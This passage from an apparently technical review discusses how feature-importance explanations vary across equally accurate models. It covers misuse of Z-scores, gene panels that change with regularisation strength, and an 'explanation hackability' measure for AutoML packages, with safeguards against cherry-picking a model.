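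The larger sample establishes only that the average gap is above zero, and the individual models are unchanged. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 42 per cent of retrained models still rank the letter first, and two retrained models differ in what they rank first about 49 per cent of the time.

Caraker and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that a *Z* of 1.96 or more limits reversals to about 2.5 per cent, apart from a small correction. Under their formula, the share of single models that reverse the order depends on *Z*/√*M*, so a *Z* of 1.96 corresponds to 19 per cent with 5 models and 35 per cent with 25. For a claim about single models, the evaluator should divide the mean gap by the standard deviation without the √*M*. In the example this gives 0.2, far below the 1.96 needed to reduce reversals to 2.5 per cent. Their data support this use of the ratio, since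 all 228 pairs for which it exceeded 1.96 reversed less than 5 per cent of the time.

A low *Z* does not prove that two features are equally important, because the evaluator may have trained too few models. The evaluator can give more information by deciding in advance how small a gap must be to count as unimportant, then reporting the estimated gap with its uncertainty. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If 30 features were all equally important, about 22 of the 435 pairs would still pass the 1.96 threshold by chance.

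### Gene panels that depend on the settings

Analysts can produce many good models by trying different settings, as well as by retraining with new seeds. An average over models with different settings depends on which settings they try. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured this dependence for models that use gene activity to distinguish tumours from normal tissue.

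The study fitted 10,000 logistic regression models, using 100 strengths of regularisation on each of 100 splits of the patients. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. The strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong regularisation and in none with weak regularisation. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits with strong regularisation and in 87 with weak regularisation.

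The study then simulated researchers who try a range of regularisation strengths, average the explanations, and publish the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the fitted models. Which model depended on where the researcher had centred the range, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists made with a conventional range. Such a range recovered about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly regularised models, while a range centred on those models recovered about 9.

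A reconstruction of a published study gave a more extreme result. Across 20 refits on resampled patients, no gene on the averaged 50-gene list appeared in every refit, and the refit that best matched the list contained only 23 of its genes.

The study proposes comparing an averaged list of important features with each model's own list and reporting the largest share that any one model includes. In the bank example, suppose a list includes every feature with a weight of at least 0.2. C lists the job and the home, D lists the letter and the home, and their average lists all three features. Each model includes two of the three, so the reported share is two-thirds, which shows that neither model supports the whole list.

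The genes may still be good markers even if the share is low, since different models may each rely on real ones. The pattern also varies with the kind of model. Boosted trees that differed only in their seeds mostly had the same explanation, so averaging them would lose less.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

When many good models give different explanations, someone can pick the model whose explanation they like. Researchers call this x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, studied the risk in AutoML packages, which train many models automatically and recommend the best. They compared two packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with two possible outcomes, using this measure:

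explanation hackability = 1 − (largest share of good models that have the same feature in their top *k*)

If the most widely shared feature is in the top *k* of 40 per cent of the good models, hackability is 0.6. For most datasets, AutoGluon's hackability was close to 0 when the margin for counting a model as good was small, while H2O's was much higher and varied more. The gap remained at wider margins. The packages' best models performed almost equally well on a common measure, the area under the ROC curve, averaging 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O.

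An explanation can still be manipulated when hackability is 0, contrary to what Woźnica and colleagues say. The home is among the top two features by Shapley value in all four of the bank's models, so hackability with *k* = 2 is 0. Yet the bank could choose C to show that the letter has no influence, or D to show that the job has none. The measure also can't reach 1, because every model has to put some features in its top *k*. With ten features and *k* = 3, the highest possible value is 0.7.

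The comparison between the packages also has two confounds, which Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge. They limited H2O to 20 models because it ran out of memory, while AutoGluon could train many more. A large collection of near-identical models would share top features and so lower AutoGluon's hackability. They also used permutation importance for all of AutoGluon's models but a mixture of methods for H2O's, including one based on the internal weights of neural networks. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models may therefore come from the mixture of methods. Recalculating importance for every model with the same code and held-out data would show how much.

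A bank can limit x-hacking, even without measuring it, by writing down its rule for choosing a model, including how to break ties in accuracy, before anyone calculates an explanation. It can also keep the rejected models so that an auditor can check what explanations they would have produced.
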